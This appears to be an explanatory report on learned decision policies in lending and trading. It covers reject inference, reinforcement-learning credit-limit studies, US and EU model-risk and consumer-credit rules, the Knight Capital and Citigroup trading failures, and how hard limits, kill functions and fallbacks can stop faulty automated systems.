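| Reweighting | Counts approved borrowers who resemble rejected ones more heavily | Such borrowers exist, and have the same risk |
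| Scaling up | Multiplies the predicted risk of rejected applicants by a chosen factor | The factor is right |
| Selection model | Models approval and repayment together | Usually, something affects approval but not repayment |
| Shadow variable | Uses a feature that predicts repayment | Given repayment and the other recorded facts, the feature did not affect approval |
| Outcomes at other lenders | Uses credit-bureau records of loans obtained elsewhere | Those borrowers and loans are comparable |

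The simplest method is to extrapolate from approved borrowers. Suppose 4% of them default at a score of 700 and 8% at 660. A straight line and a curve that doubles with every 40-point drop both fit these rates exactly, but they give different predictions at 580. The straight line predicts 16%, below the 20% break-even rate in the example above, so the lender would approve. The doubling curve predicts 32%, so the lender would refuse.

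Shadow variables are hard to find in lending, because a bank that knows of a good predictor of repayment will normally use it to decide whom to approve. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) revisits data from a German bank that its author had helped to analyse in 2013. The bank accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, and 169 of them defaulted. The paper argues that the data do not identify the selection bias that the 2013 analysis tried to correct. Without further assumptions, the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 2% to 61%. The author also found two errors in the original data preparation, including a variable coded differently in the accepted and rejected files, but neither changed the conclusions.

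The same paper cites a 2026 study by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, who found that when a lender repeatedly retrains its model, reject inference can raise accuracy while recall collapses. Recall is the share of target cases that a model finds. Accuracy can be a poor guide when defaults are rare. A model that predicted no defaults would be 96% accurate on the German bank's accepted loans but would find none of the defaulters.

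A model's agreement with past rejections does not show that the rejections were right, though researchers sometimes treat it as evidence that they were. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of small-business lending in Malaysia, applied a scorecard built on approved applicants to 264 rejected ones. The scorecard rated 256 as high risk and none as low risk, and the study concluded that the rejections reflected genuine credit risk. But the scorecard could match the lender's decisions even if both were wrong, because nobody observed whether any of the 264 would have repaid.

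Lenders can use reject inference to find out how much a decision depends on their assumptions. A lender may not need a test if every plausible curve puts the default rate well above break-even. But where the curves conflict, as they do at 580, approving a few applicants at random is more useful than building another statistical model.

### Credit limits learned from Rappi's card data

After issuing a card, a lender must decide how much the customer may borrow. Learned policies seem suited to this because the decision recurs. *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit* (2022) credits Trench and colleagues with an early version of this approach in 2003, which chose credit-line increases and interest-rate cuts at regular intervals.

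Alfonso-Sánchez, Solano and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Credit Limit Adjustments Under Adversarial Goals Using Reinforcement Learning*, used data from Rappi, a Latin American delivery app that also issues credit cards. The policy either raised a customer's limit by a fixed percentage or left it alone, since nearly all past increases had been the same percentage. The team used 12,258 customers to build a simulator and 11,101 to train the policy. The reward was the expected profit from raising the limit, less the expected profit from leaving it unchanged, over three months. For action $a$, the expected profit is

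$$3\,i\,\bar R(a)(1-p)-p\,\ell\,[B+c\,(L(a)-B)]$$

where $i$ is the monthly interest rate, $\bar R(a)$ the predicted average balance, $p$ the probability of default and $\ell$ the share of the debt lost in a default. $B$ is the current balance, $L(a)$ the limit and $c$ the share of unused credit that a customer is likely to spend before defaulting. The second term is the provision, money the lender sets aside for expected losses.

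In this calculation, raising a customer's limit does not change the probability of default, $p$. Take a customer who owes $300 on a $500 limit, pays 5% interest a month and has a 5% chance of default, with $\ell$ at 70% and $c$ at 50%. Raising the limit to $700 increases the provision from $14 to $17.50, and about $25 of extra borrowing would cover the difference. If the higher limit also raised the chance of default to 6%, the provision would be $21 and the customer would have to borrow about $53 extra.

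Reinforcement learning is also less necessary here than it seems. Each training step is a different customer rather than a later month for the same one. The policy's inputs include how much its earlier decisions have added to total provisions, but that total does not affect any later reward. The best rule under this reward is therefore to raise a customer's limit whenever doing so raises the expected profit from that customer.

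Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues used the simulator to compare the learned policy with raising limits at random, for everyone, for nobody, for customers without arrears, for those with high credit scores, and according to a model of Rappi's past decisions. The learned policy earned the most and recommended an increase for 19% of customers. However, the simulator's errors in predicting balances added up to 54% of the total owed. Rappi had also favoured high-value customers for increases, so the simulator may count borrowing that would have happened anyway as an effect of a higher limit.

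The team rejected live experiments, arguing that seemingly random limits would give customers a poor experience. Yet their paper cites a trial by Aydin (2022) in which a large Turkish bank randomly chose which preapproved customers would get a limit increase. Customers borrowed an extra 0.11 lira in the first quarter for each lira added to their limit. A similar trial at Rappi could have measured the effect that the team had to guess with its simulator, at least for customers the company already considered safe.

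### Two simulated policies at Advanzia Bank

Bousoulas and Grassitelli (2025), in *AI-Powered Credit Limit Decisions for Revolving Credit*, tested two learned policies for Advanzia Bank in Luxembourg. Each month, a policy could only keep a customer's limit unchanged or raise it by up to 40%. The reward was again expected profit. The 1,000 customers were simulated, with behaviour modelled on German cardholders with weak credit histories. The table compares the policies with a conventional optimiser that knew exactly how the simulated customers would behave.

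| Method | Profit over 24 months | Monthly profit once stable |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional optimiser | €458,000 | about €31,000 |
| Double deep Q-network | €349,000 | about €24,000 |
| Actor–critic | €312,000 | about €27,000 |

The learned policies earned 76% and 68% of the optimiser's profit. The paper's conclusion gives a profit of over €380,000 for the better policy, which does not match its results. Bousoulas and Grassitelli argue that a learned policy could adapt when customers' behaviour changes, while the optimiser suits a stable and well-understood market. They leave tests under an economic downturn to future work, so the main argument for using a learned policy remains untested.

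This simulator also assumes that borrowing more does not make customers more likely to default. Credit limits started between €100 and €500 and rose to averages of about €8,400 and €8,800 under the learned policies. Increases that large would probably affect the ability of people with weak credit histories to repay. Because the simulator ignores this possibility, its results cannot establish that the policies are safe for these customers or that the simulated profit would occur in practice.

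Neither study documents live use. The Rappi paper proposes a deployment procedure and recommends that a human analyst agree to each final decision. Neither team tested the recommended limits on customers to see whether they would increase profit, defaults or financial hardship.

### The end of SR 11-7

US bank regulators use "model risk" to mean the danger of relying on a faulty or misused model. From 2011, their main guidance on it was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The table lists the new guidance's main parts and what each could mean for a policy that sets credit limits.

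| Part of the guidance | What it recommends | Use for a credit-limit policy |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Examine the design, assumptions and data, generally before first use | Ask whether higher limits can raise defaults in the simulator |
| Outcomes analysis | Compare the model's outputs with real results | Check profits and defaults at the limits customers received |
| Monitoring | Check performance as customers, products and markets change | Look for rising defaults after limit increases |
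| Inventory | Keep information on models in use or development | List the default model, simulator and policy, and how they depend on each other |
| Effective challenge | Have independent experts criticise the model, with the standing to get it changed | Let them delay or prevent a launch |
| Vendor models | Validate and monitor them, even if the vendor withholds code or data | Ask which applicants had known outcomes |

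Validation could have revealed the fixed default probabilities in both studies. Outcomes analysis is weaker, because a bank observes repayment only for approved customers and only at the credit limits they received. A model could pass outcomes analysis every year and still be wrong about everyone it rejects. The guidance tells banks to consider data limitations but does not discuss outcomes that are missing because of banks' own decisions.

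The guidance is not itself enforceable. Under it, non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators may still act if poorly managed model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says more narrowly that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

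Tolomia (2026) reports in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that federal examiners still ask banks about AI governance and vendors during routine examinations. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, also have questions and risk tiers that their umbrella group published in September, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

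### Does a policy that sets limits count as a model?

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". A default score is clearly an estimate, but a credit limit is an action, so a bank might argue that a policy that sets limits is not a model.

That argument fails for a Q-learning policy, which estimates the value of every possible limit and picks the limit with the highest estimate. It is more plausible for an actor–critic policy, in which one network (the critic) estimates value during training while another (the actor) learns which action to take. After training, the bank can run the actor alone, which outputs the probability of choosing each action rather than an estimate about the customer. Read literally, the definition might cover one of Advanzia's policies and not the other, though both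 do the same job. It makes more sense to treat the whole system as a model, because both policies come from estimates of default, borrowing and profit.

The exclusion of generative and "agentic" AI is harder to interpret because SR 26-2 does not define "agentic". Reinforcement-learning researchers call any learner that takes actions an agent, and Bousoulas and Grassitelli describe their two policies as agentic AI. In industry, the word now more often means a system, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. A small network that chooses among ten limits is not agentic in that sense.

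The OCC offered some clarification on 4 November 2026 in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI in general.) The framework covers credit decisions. According to the OCC, April's principles apply to systems that are neither generative nor agentic, and the new framework is more relevant to those that are. The OCC suggests judging risk by the possible consequences, the degree of human oversight and how much agency the bank has transferred to the system. For example, it says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with drafting.

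This suggests the connection to customers' accounts matters more than the learning method. A policy that recommends limits to an analyst fits most naturally under SR 26-2. If the same policy changes limits by itself, a bank could reasonably call it agentic. A bank should not be able to avoid scrutiny by choosing the more convenient label, so it makes sense to apply the April principles to the policy's estimates and the November controls to its authority to act. Under SR 26-2, banks are still expected to choose suitable controls for the systems it excludes.

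The November framework is not binding either. It creates no new requirements for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework distinguishes a person who approves each action beforehand from one who monitors the system and can intervene in practice. The agencies said in April that they planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including agentic AI, so their position may change.

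### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Model-risk guidance mainly protects banks, while borrowers' rights come from separate laws. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally respond to a completed application within 30 days. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It cannot say only that the applicant did not reach the required score, and the regulation makes no exception for complex models. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also lets the applicant get a free copy and dispute errors in it.

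These rules cover refusals of a customer's application for a higher limit and many reductions in existing limits. They do not cover a decision to leave a limit unchanged when the customer has not applied for an increase. A US bank with a policy like Rappi's would therefore not have to explain its decision to the 81% of customers whose limits it did not raise, unless they had applied.

Decisions are also harder to explain when the policy maximises profit. The Rappi policy favoured customers who paid high interest rates, so the true reason for refusing someone might be that their rate was too low to justify the increase. "Insufficient income" would sound more familiar but would be false. Even an accurate reason explains only how the lender reached its decision. If the model was trained on no borrowers with scores below 660, the lender can correctly say that a low score led to the refusal without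 having good evidence that the applicant would have defaulted.

Federal law gives US applicants no general right to have a person review an automated refusal.

### Human review in the European Union

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A lender may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the borrower explicitly consents. Where the lender relies on a contract or consent, the borrower has the right to ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

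SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling makes it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a person who almost always follows the score. An analyst who routinely approved whatever credit limit a learned policy recommended would raise the same problem.

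In February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company used their data to reach the result, and that a complex formula is not enough. The EU's new consumer credit directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, adds a specific right to human intervention when a lender assesses creditworthiness automatically. It also forbids lenders from granting credit that a consumer has not requested and agreed to, so a bank would probably need the customer's agreement before a policy raised a card limit.

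The EU AI Act classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. The default model behind a credit-limit policy clearly falls into this class. It is less clear whether the policy itself does, because it issues a limit and not a score, which raises much the same doubt under SR 26-2. The Act's stated reason for the classification is access to financial resources, which favours including the policy. Once the postponed rules apply, people significantly affected by decisions based on these systems will be able to ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

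Human review helps most when the reviewer can consider information the model lacks, such as proof of a new job. If the reviewer approves the loan, the lender learns whether an applicant below the cutoff repays, which it rarely gets to observe. These outcomes are confounded in the same way as those from the loan officers' exceptions, because the reviewer chose people with better prospects than their records suggested. The lender should record the reason for each reversal and, when it retrains the model, keep these loans separate from the ones it approved at random.

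## Knight Capital and Citigroup: risk limits and stopping a system

Knight Capital was running conventional software when its trading failed in 2012, and Citigroup's failure in 2022 began when a trader typed a number into the wrong box. Neither case involved a learned policy, but a learned policy would send its orders through similar systems, subject to similar limits. Regulators have published detailed accounts of how those limits and the people watching them performed. Both firms had minutes to intervene, whereas a lender can take days to review a refused loan.

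### Knight's eighth server

Knight, a US broker, handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split each customer's order (the parent) into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the failure to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

The old code, called Power Peg, counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped once the order was complete. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

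In late July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg, which reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed the omission.

On 1 August the flag started Power Peg on the eighth server, where it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled. The router turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

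Knight's staff had a warning before the market opened at 9:30, when an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen. The screen did not display the limits or issue alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted shares came from.

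Knight's technology team then tried to fix the problem while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Power Peg was still on those servers, so incoming orders activated it there too. Knight had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a faulty system.

At the average pace that morning, Knight added about $2.5 million of unwanted positions every second, so the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. No person could have enforced that limit by watching a screen. An automatic block at $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. With the same proportional loss, Knight would have lost about $7 million.

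A limit on the size of each order would probably not have helped, because the average trade was only about 100 shares. Knight needed a check on the total, such as comparing the shares leaving the router with the shares customers had ordered. It already had an automatic, loss-triggered shutdown for some strategies in one trading group, but not for the router.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the trader entered 58 million as the number of index units instead of the value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the resulting basket of 349 orders was worth $444 billion.

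The trader checked the value in one field on the screen. That field depended on an index price from an external data feed. The feed was unavailable, so the software used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale of $58 million. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

Citigroup's order system had two kinds of limit. A hard block cancelled an order and a trader could not override it, while a soft block only produced a warning. The system listed 711 warnings of both kinds in one pop-up window, with 18 visible at a time. The trader overrode all the soft warnings without scrolling through them, then clicked "OK" on a second window that showed a remaining value of about $196 billion.

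| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The next system rejected them (missing data or closed markets) | 7 | $7 billion |
| Controls suspended them after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold the remaining $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the basket, about 14 minutes after placing it. The hard blocks worked as designed, but they applied a $2 billion limit to each order separately, and none covered the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had a block on whole baskets since 2013, and it would have cancelled this one entirely. But that block's limit was $4 billion in 2022, so it would still have allowed a mistaken basket nearly 70 times the intended size.

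Two teams were supposed to watch for such errors. One was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. The other team's software filtered out most of the relevant alerts, and the team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader found the mistake after noticing that the bank's position was $800 million short and growing when it should have been over $1 billion long.

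At Citigroup, human intervention first overrode a safeguard and later stopped the selling. The selling was stopped in time to limit the damage largely because the execution algorithm was spreading the sale over the whole day. In 14 minutes it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it received. European share indices still dropped sharply for a few minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the safety of UK banks, had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls and fined it a further £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024). Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time and had not followed an order through all of them. In another part of the business, traders had changed a maximum-value control 985 times in about a year without the required approval, so that control was closer to a soft block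 than a hard one.

### US limits on market access

Knight had broken the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have two kinds of financial control, both "reasonably designed" to work before an order reaches the market.

- Capital and credit thresholds stop orders that would take a customer or the whole firm over a total set in advance.
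- Error controls stop orders with an inappropriate price or size, whether individually or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates.

A broker must also describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. In its certificate for 2012, Knight stated only that it had "processes" to comply. In its reviews, Knight had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) had brought under the rule.

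Recent proposals have not targeted these limits. In July 2025 the SEC asked for comments on extending the market access rule's existing record-keeping requirements, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping* (2025). In June 2026 it proposed repealing some other rules on trading between exchanges. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) lists the market access rule among the rules that would need matching amendments if the repeal went ahead.

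### Kill functions and testing in the EU

The EU's rules are more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all orders that have not yet traded. To cancel only some orders, a firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each one. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that the function need not be a single button, but a single decision must be enough to withdraw all orders.

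RTS 6 requires pre-trade limits on an order's price, value and volume, and on the number of messages a firm sends. It also requires the system to switch off after a strategy has repeated a set number of times, and to stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. Before a firm can send an order that a limit has blocked, its risk managers must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it, whereas Citigroup's trader could override the soft blocks alone.

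Firms must test algorithms away from the live market, and a person chosen by senior management must approve each launch or substantial update. Firms must record who made each software change, who approved it and when. Someone independent of the trader must monitor trading as it happens, and alerts must arrive within five seconds of an unusual event. At its average pace, Knight would have added about $12 million of positions in five seconds, so firms need an automatic limit as well as fast alerts.

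ESMA reviewed firms' limits after a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries that involved Citigroup's orders. Under ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a limit that a trader or trading desk can override does not count as a hard block, and traders should not be able to get around a block by dividing the order. To catch an algorithm stuck in a loop, firms should also compare the running total of child orders with the parent order, a check that Knight lacked.

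In its non-binding briefing, ESMA (2026) also recommends that firms consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. It says firms should also allow for the risks of reinforcement-learning signals when they set limits. The EU AI Act does not currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk, so the human oversight duties that will apply to credit scoring do not cover it. RTS 6 is therefore the more important protection for a learned trading policy.

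### A penalty, a constraint and a block

Developers can try to make a learned policy avoid large losses in three ways. The simplest is to subtract a penalty from the reward. With $R$ for the profit before rare losses, $C$ for those losses and $\lambda$ for the size of the penalty, the learner looks for the policy that achieves

$$\max_\pi\; E_\pi[R]-\lambda E_\pi[C]$$

In constrained reinforcement learning, the developers instead set a maximum expected cost, $d$:

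$$\max_\pi\; E_\pi[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad E_\pi[C]\le d$$

A common method raises $\lambda$ during training while the average cost is above $d$ and lowers it when the average cost is below $d$. Developers then don't have to guess the right penalty, but the limit still applies only to the average cost.

Suppose policy A earns $3 million a day but has a 0.1% chance each day of losing $1 billion. Policy B earns $1.5 million a day with no such risk. A's expected loss is 0.1% of $1 billion, or $1 million, so A satisfies an expected-loss limit of $1 million a day. A also earns more, so the constrained learner chooses it. A penalty of one dollar per dollar lost gives the same result, because A scores $2 million and B $1.5 million. Over 250 trading days, A has a 22% chance of losing $1 billion at least once.

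Developers can limit the average loss over the worst days instead of over all days. A loses an average of $100 million a day over its worst 1% of days, so a $10 million limit would rule it out. This is an improvement, but it depends on a good estimate of how often the loss happens. A loss this rare has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 days of records. The estimated loss would then be zero, and no penalty or constraint based on those records would count against A.

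Estimating a policy's expected cost from past records requires the same causal conditions as estimating its reward. If those conditions do not hold, a policy can appear to satisfy a constraint on past data but violate it in use.

A hard block outside the policy checks each action just before it takes effect. If the action exceeds the limit, the block reduces it, rejects it or substitutes a fallback. If the block stops the policy from holding more than $50 million of shares, bought outright, the policy cannot lose more than $50 million on what it holds at any one time, and nobody has to estimate the chance of a crash to set that bound. The shield in the simulated trading study worked this way.

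A block can only use quantities available before the action, so it limits exposure rather than loss. This matters for a short sale, where the seller must later buy the shares back at a price that has no upper limit. A policy that repeatedly loses money and starts again also needs a limit on its total losses. A block also needs correct data. Citigroup's soft block on the total value of a basket relied on the same missing price as the misleading field on the screen, so it warned only that the value could not be found. A safer design would have refused any basket whose value it could not calculate.

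Limits on size can also miss market manipulation. FMSB describes a hypothetical learning algorithm that learns to get better prices by placing large orders and quickly cancelling them, which misleads other traders. Catching and stopping this requires monitoring the algorithm's behaviour over time and having a person or system that can halt it.

The three methods work best together. A penalty or constraint trains the policy to stay away from the limit, so the block rarely has to act, and the block covers cases that training missed. Evaluators need to test the policy with the block in place, because the two together behave differently from the policy alone. The log should record both the action the policy chose and the action that took effect. Otherwise, anyone who retrains the policy may attribute the results of the safer replacement action to the policy's original choice.

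### A maximum dose

The medical counterpart of a position limit is a maximum dose, which the infusion pump or prescribing software enforces whatever the policy recommends. As with child orders, a hospital needs to limit the running total as well as each dose. Under a cap of 500 ml an hour, a policy could still give a patient 12 litres of fluid in a day.

Many dose limits depend on the patient's weight, which creates a risk like the one at Citigroup. If someone enters a 70 kg patient's weight in pounds, the software records 154 kg and allows more than twice the correct maximum. A hard block calculated from that weight would not detect the error. The software could compare the entry with earlier weights and prompt a nurse to confirm any large change.

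A maximum dose also does not protect a patient who gets too little. A trading program that sends no orders usually stays within its limits, but a policy that withholds a vasopressor from a patient in shock can be as dangerous as one that gives too much. A minimum dose is harder to automate because some patients should not receive the drug at all. When blood pressure stays low and the policy recommends no vasopressor, alerting a doctor is safer than automatically giving a minimum dose.

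Doctors sometimes have good reason to exceed the usual maximum dose. The RTS 6 procedure for exceptions, which requires a second person's approval, would suit a planned high dose but could take too long in an emergency. A hospital could prevent the policy from ever exceeding the maximum, but let the treating doctor do so after seeing a warning and record why. The doctor would then be making a separate clinical decision rather than approving the policy's excessive dose with a click.

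### When stopping causes harm

A kill function cancels orders that have not yet traded, but it does not undo completed trades. When Knight's router stopped, the firm still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions. Stopping a system can also leave a firm unhedged. The Citigroup trader was hedging a client's trade that exposed the bank to about $1.1 billion of shares. Without any hedge, a 1% fall in prices would have cost the bank about $11 million.

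Interrupting treatment can be worse than interrupting trading. If a vasopressor infusion stops suddenly, a patient in septic shock may lose blood pressure within minutes. These risks are good reasons not to switch everything off, but they don't justify leaving a faulty policy in control. A firm or hospital can stop the policy without stopping the trading or treatment by handing the next decision to a simpler rule or a person.

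RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and to have another way to manage the orders and positions it leaves behind. For an execution algorithm, the fallback might cancel open orders, keep existing hedges and let a trader reduce the other positions gradually, because selling everything immediately could move prices as badly as the original fault.

For an infusion, the fallback might continue at the last rate a clinician confirmed, sound an alarm and pass control to the nurse and doctor. Continuing at the policy's last rate would be dangerous if that rate was wrong. Even the confirmed rate may be wrong an hour later, so the fallback needs a time limit, its own dose limits and someone close enough to take over quickly. If nobody is, the hospital has no safe fallback and should not let the policy control the pump.

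Returning to an earlier version can also be unsafe. Knight's technology team restored old code on seven servers, but that code responded to the reused flag in a way nobody had tested. A hospital that restored last year's dosing policy could have a similar problem if it had since changed how it records doses. The fallback has to work with current data, including when some are missing, and should not depend on the part that failed.

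Staff also need to know in advance when to stop a system. Knight's team looked for the cause while the router kept trading, but it would have been better to disconnect it before investigating. A written trigger, such as any position above its limit, would have let the person on duty act without knowing the cause. That person, and anyone covering for them, needs the authority to stop the system and practice in doing so.

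Where to set the trigger depends partly on the harm done by false alarms. Unnecessary stops might cost a trading firm $50,000 a month, or $600,000 a year. A 1% annual chance of a loss as large as Knight's costs an average of $4.6 million a year, so a trigger that prevented such a loss would be worthwhile even with frequent false alarms. A hospital can tolerate fewer false alarms, because each unnecessary handover takes a nurse or doctor away from other patients and can introduce mistakes.

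Restarting a policy needs as much care as stopping it. The market or the patient will have changed while it was off, and its records may not include trades made or doses given by hand. Before turning it back on, operators should find the cause of the stop, update the policy's records and check that its next action is within the limits.
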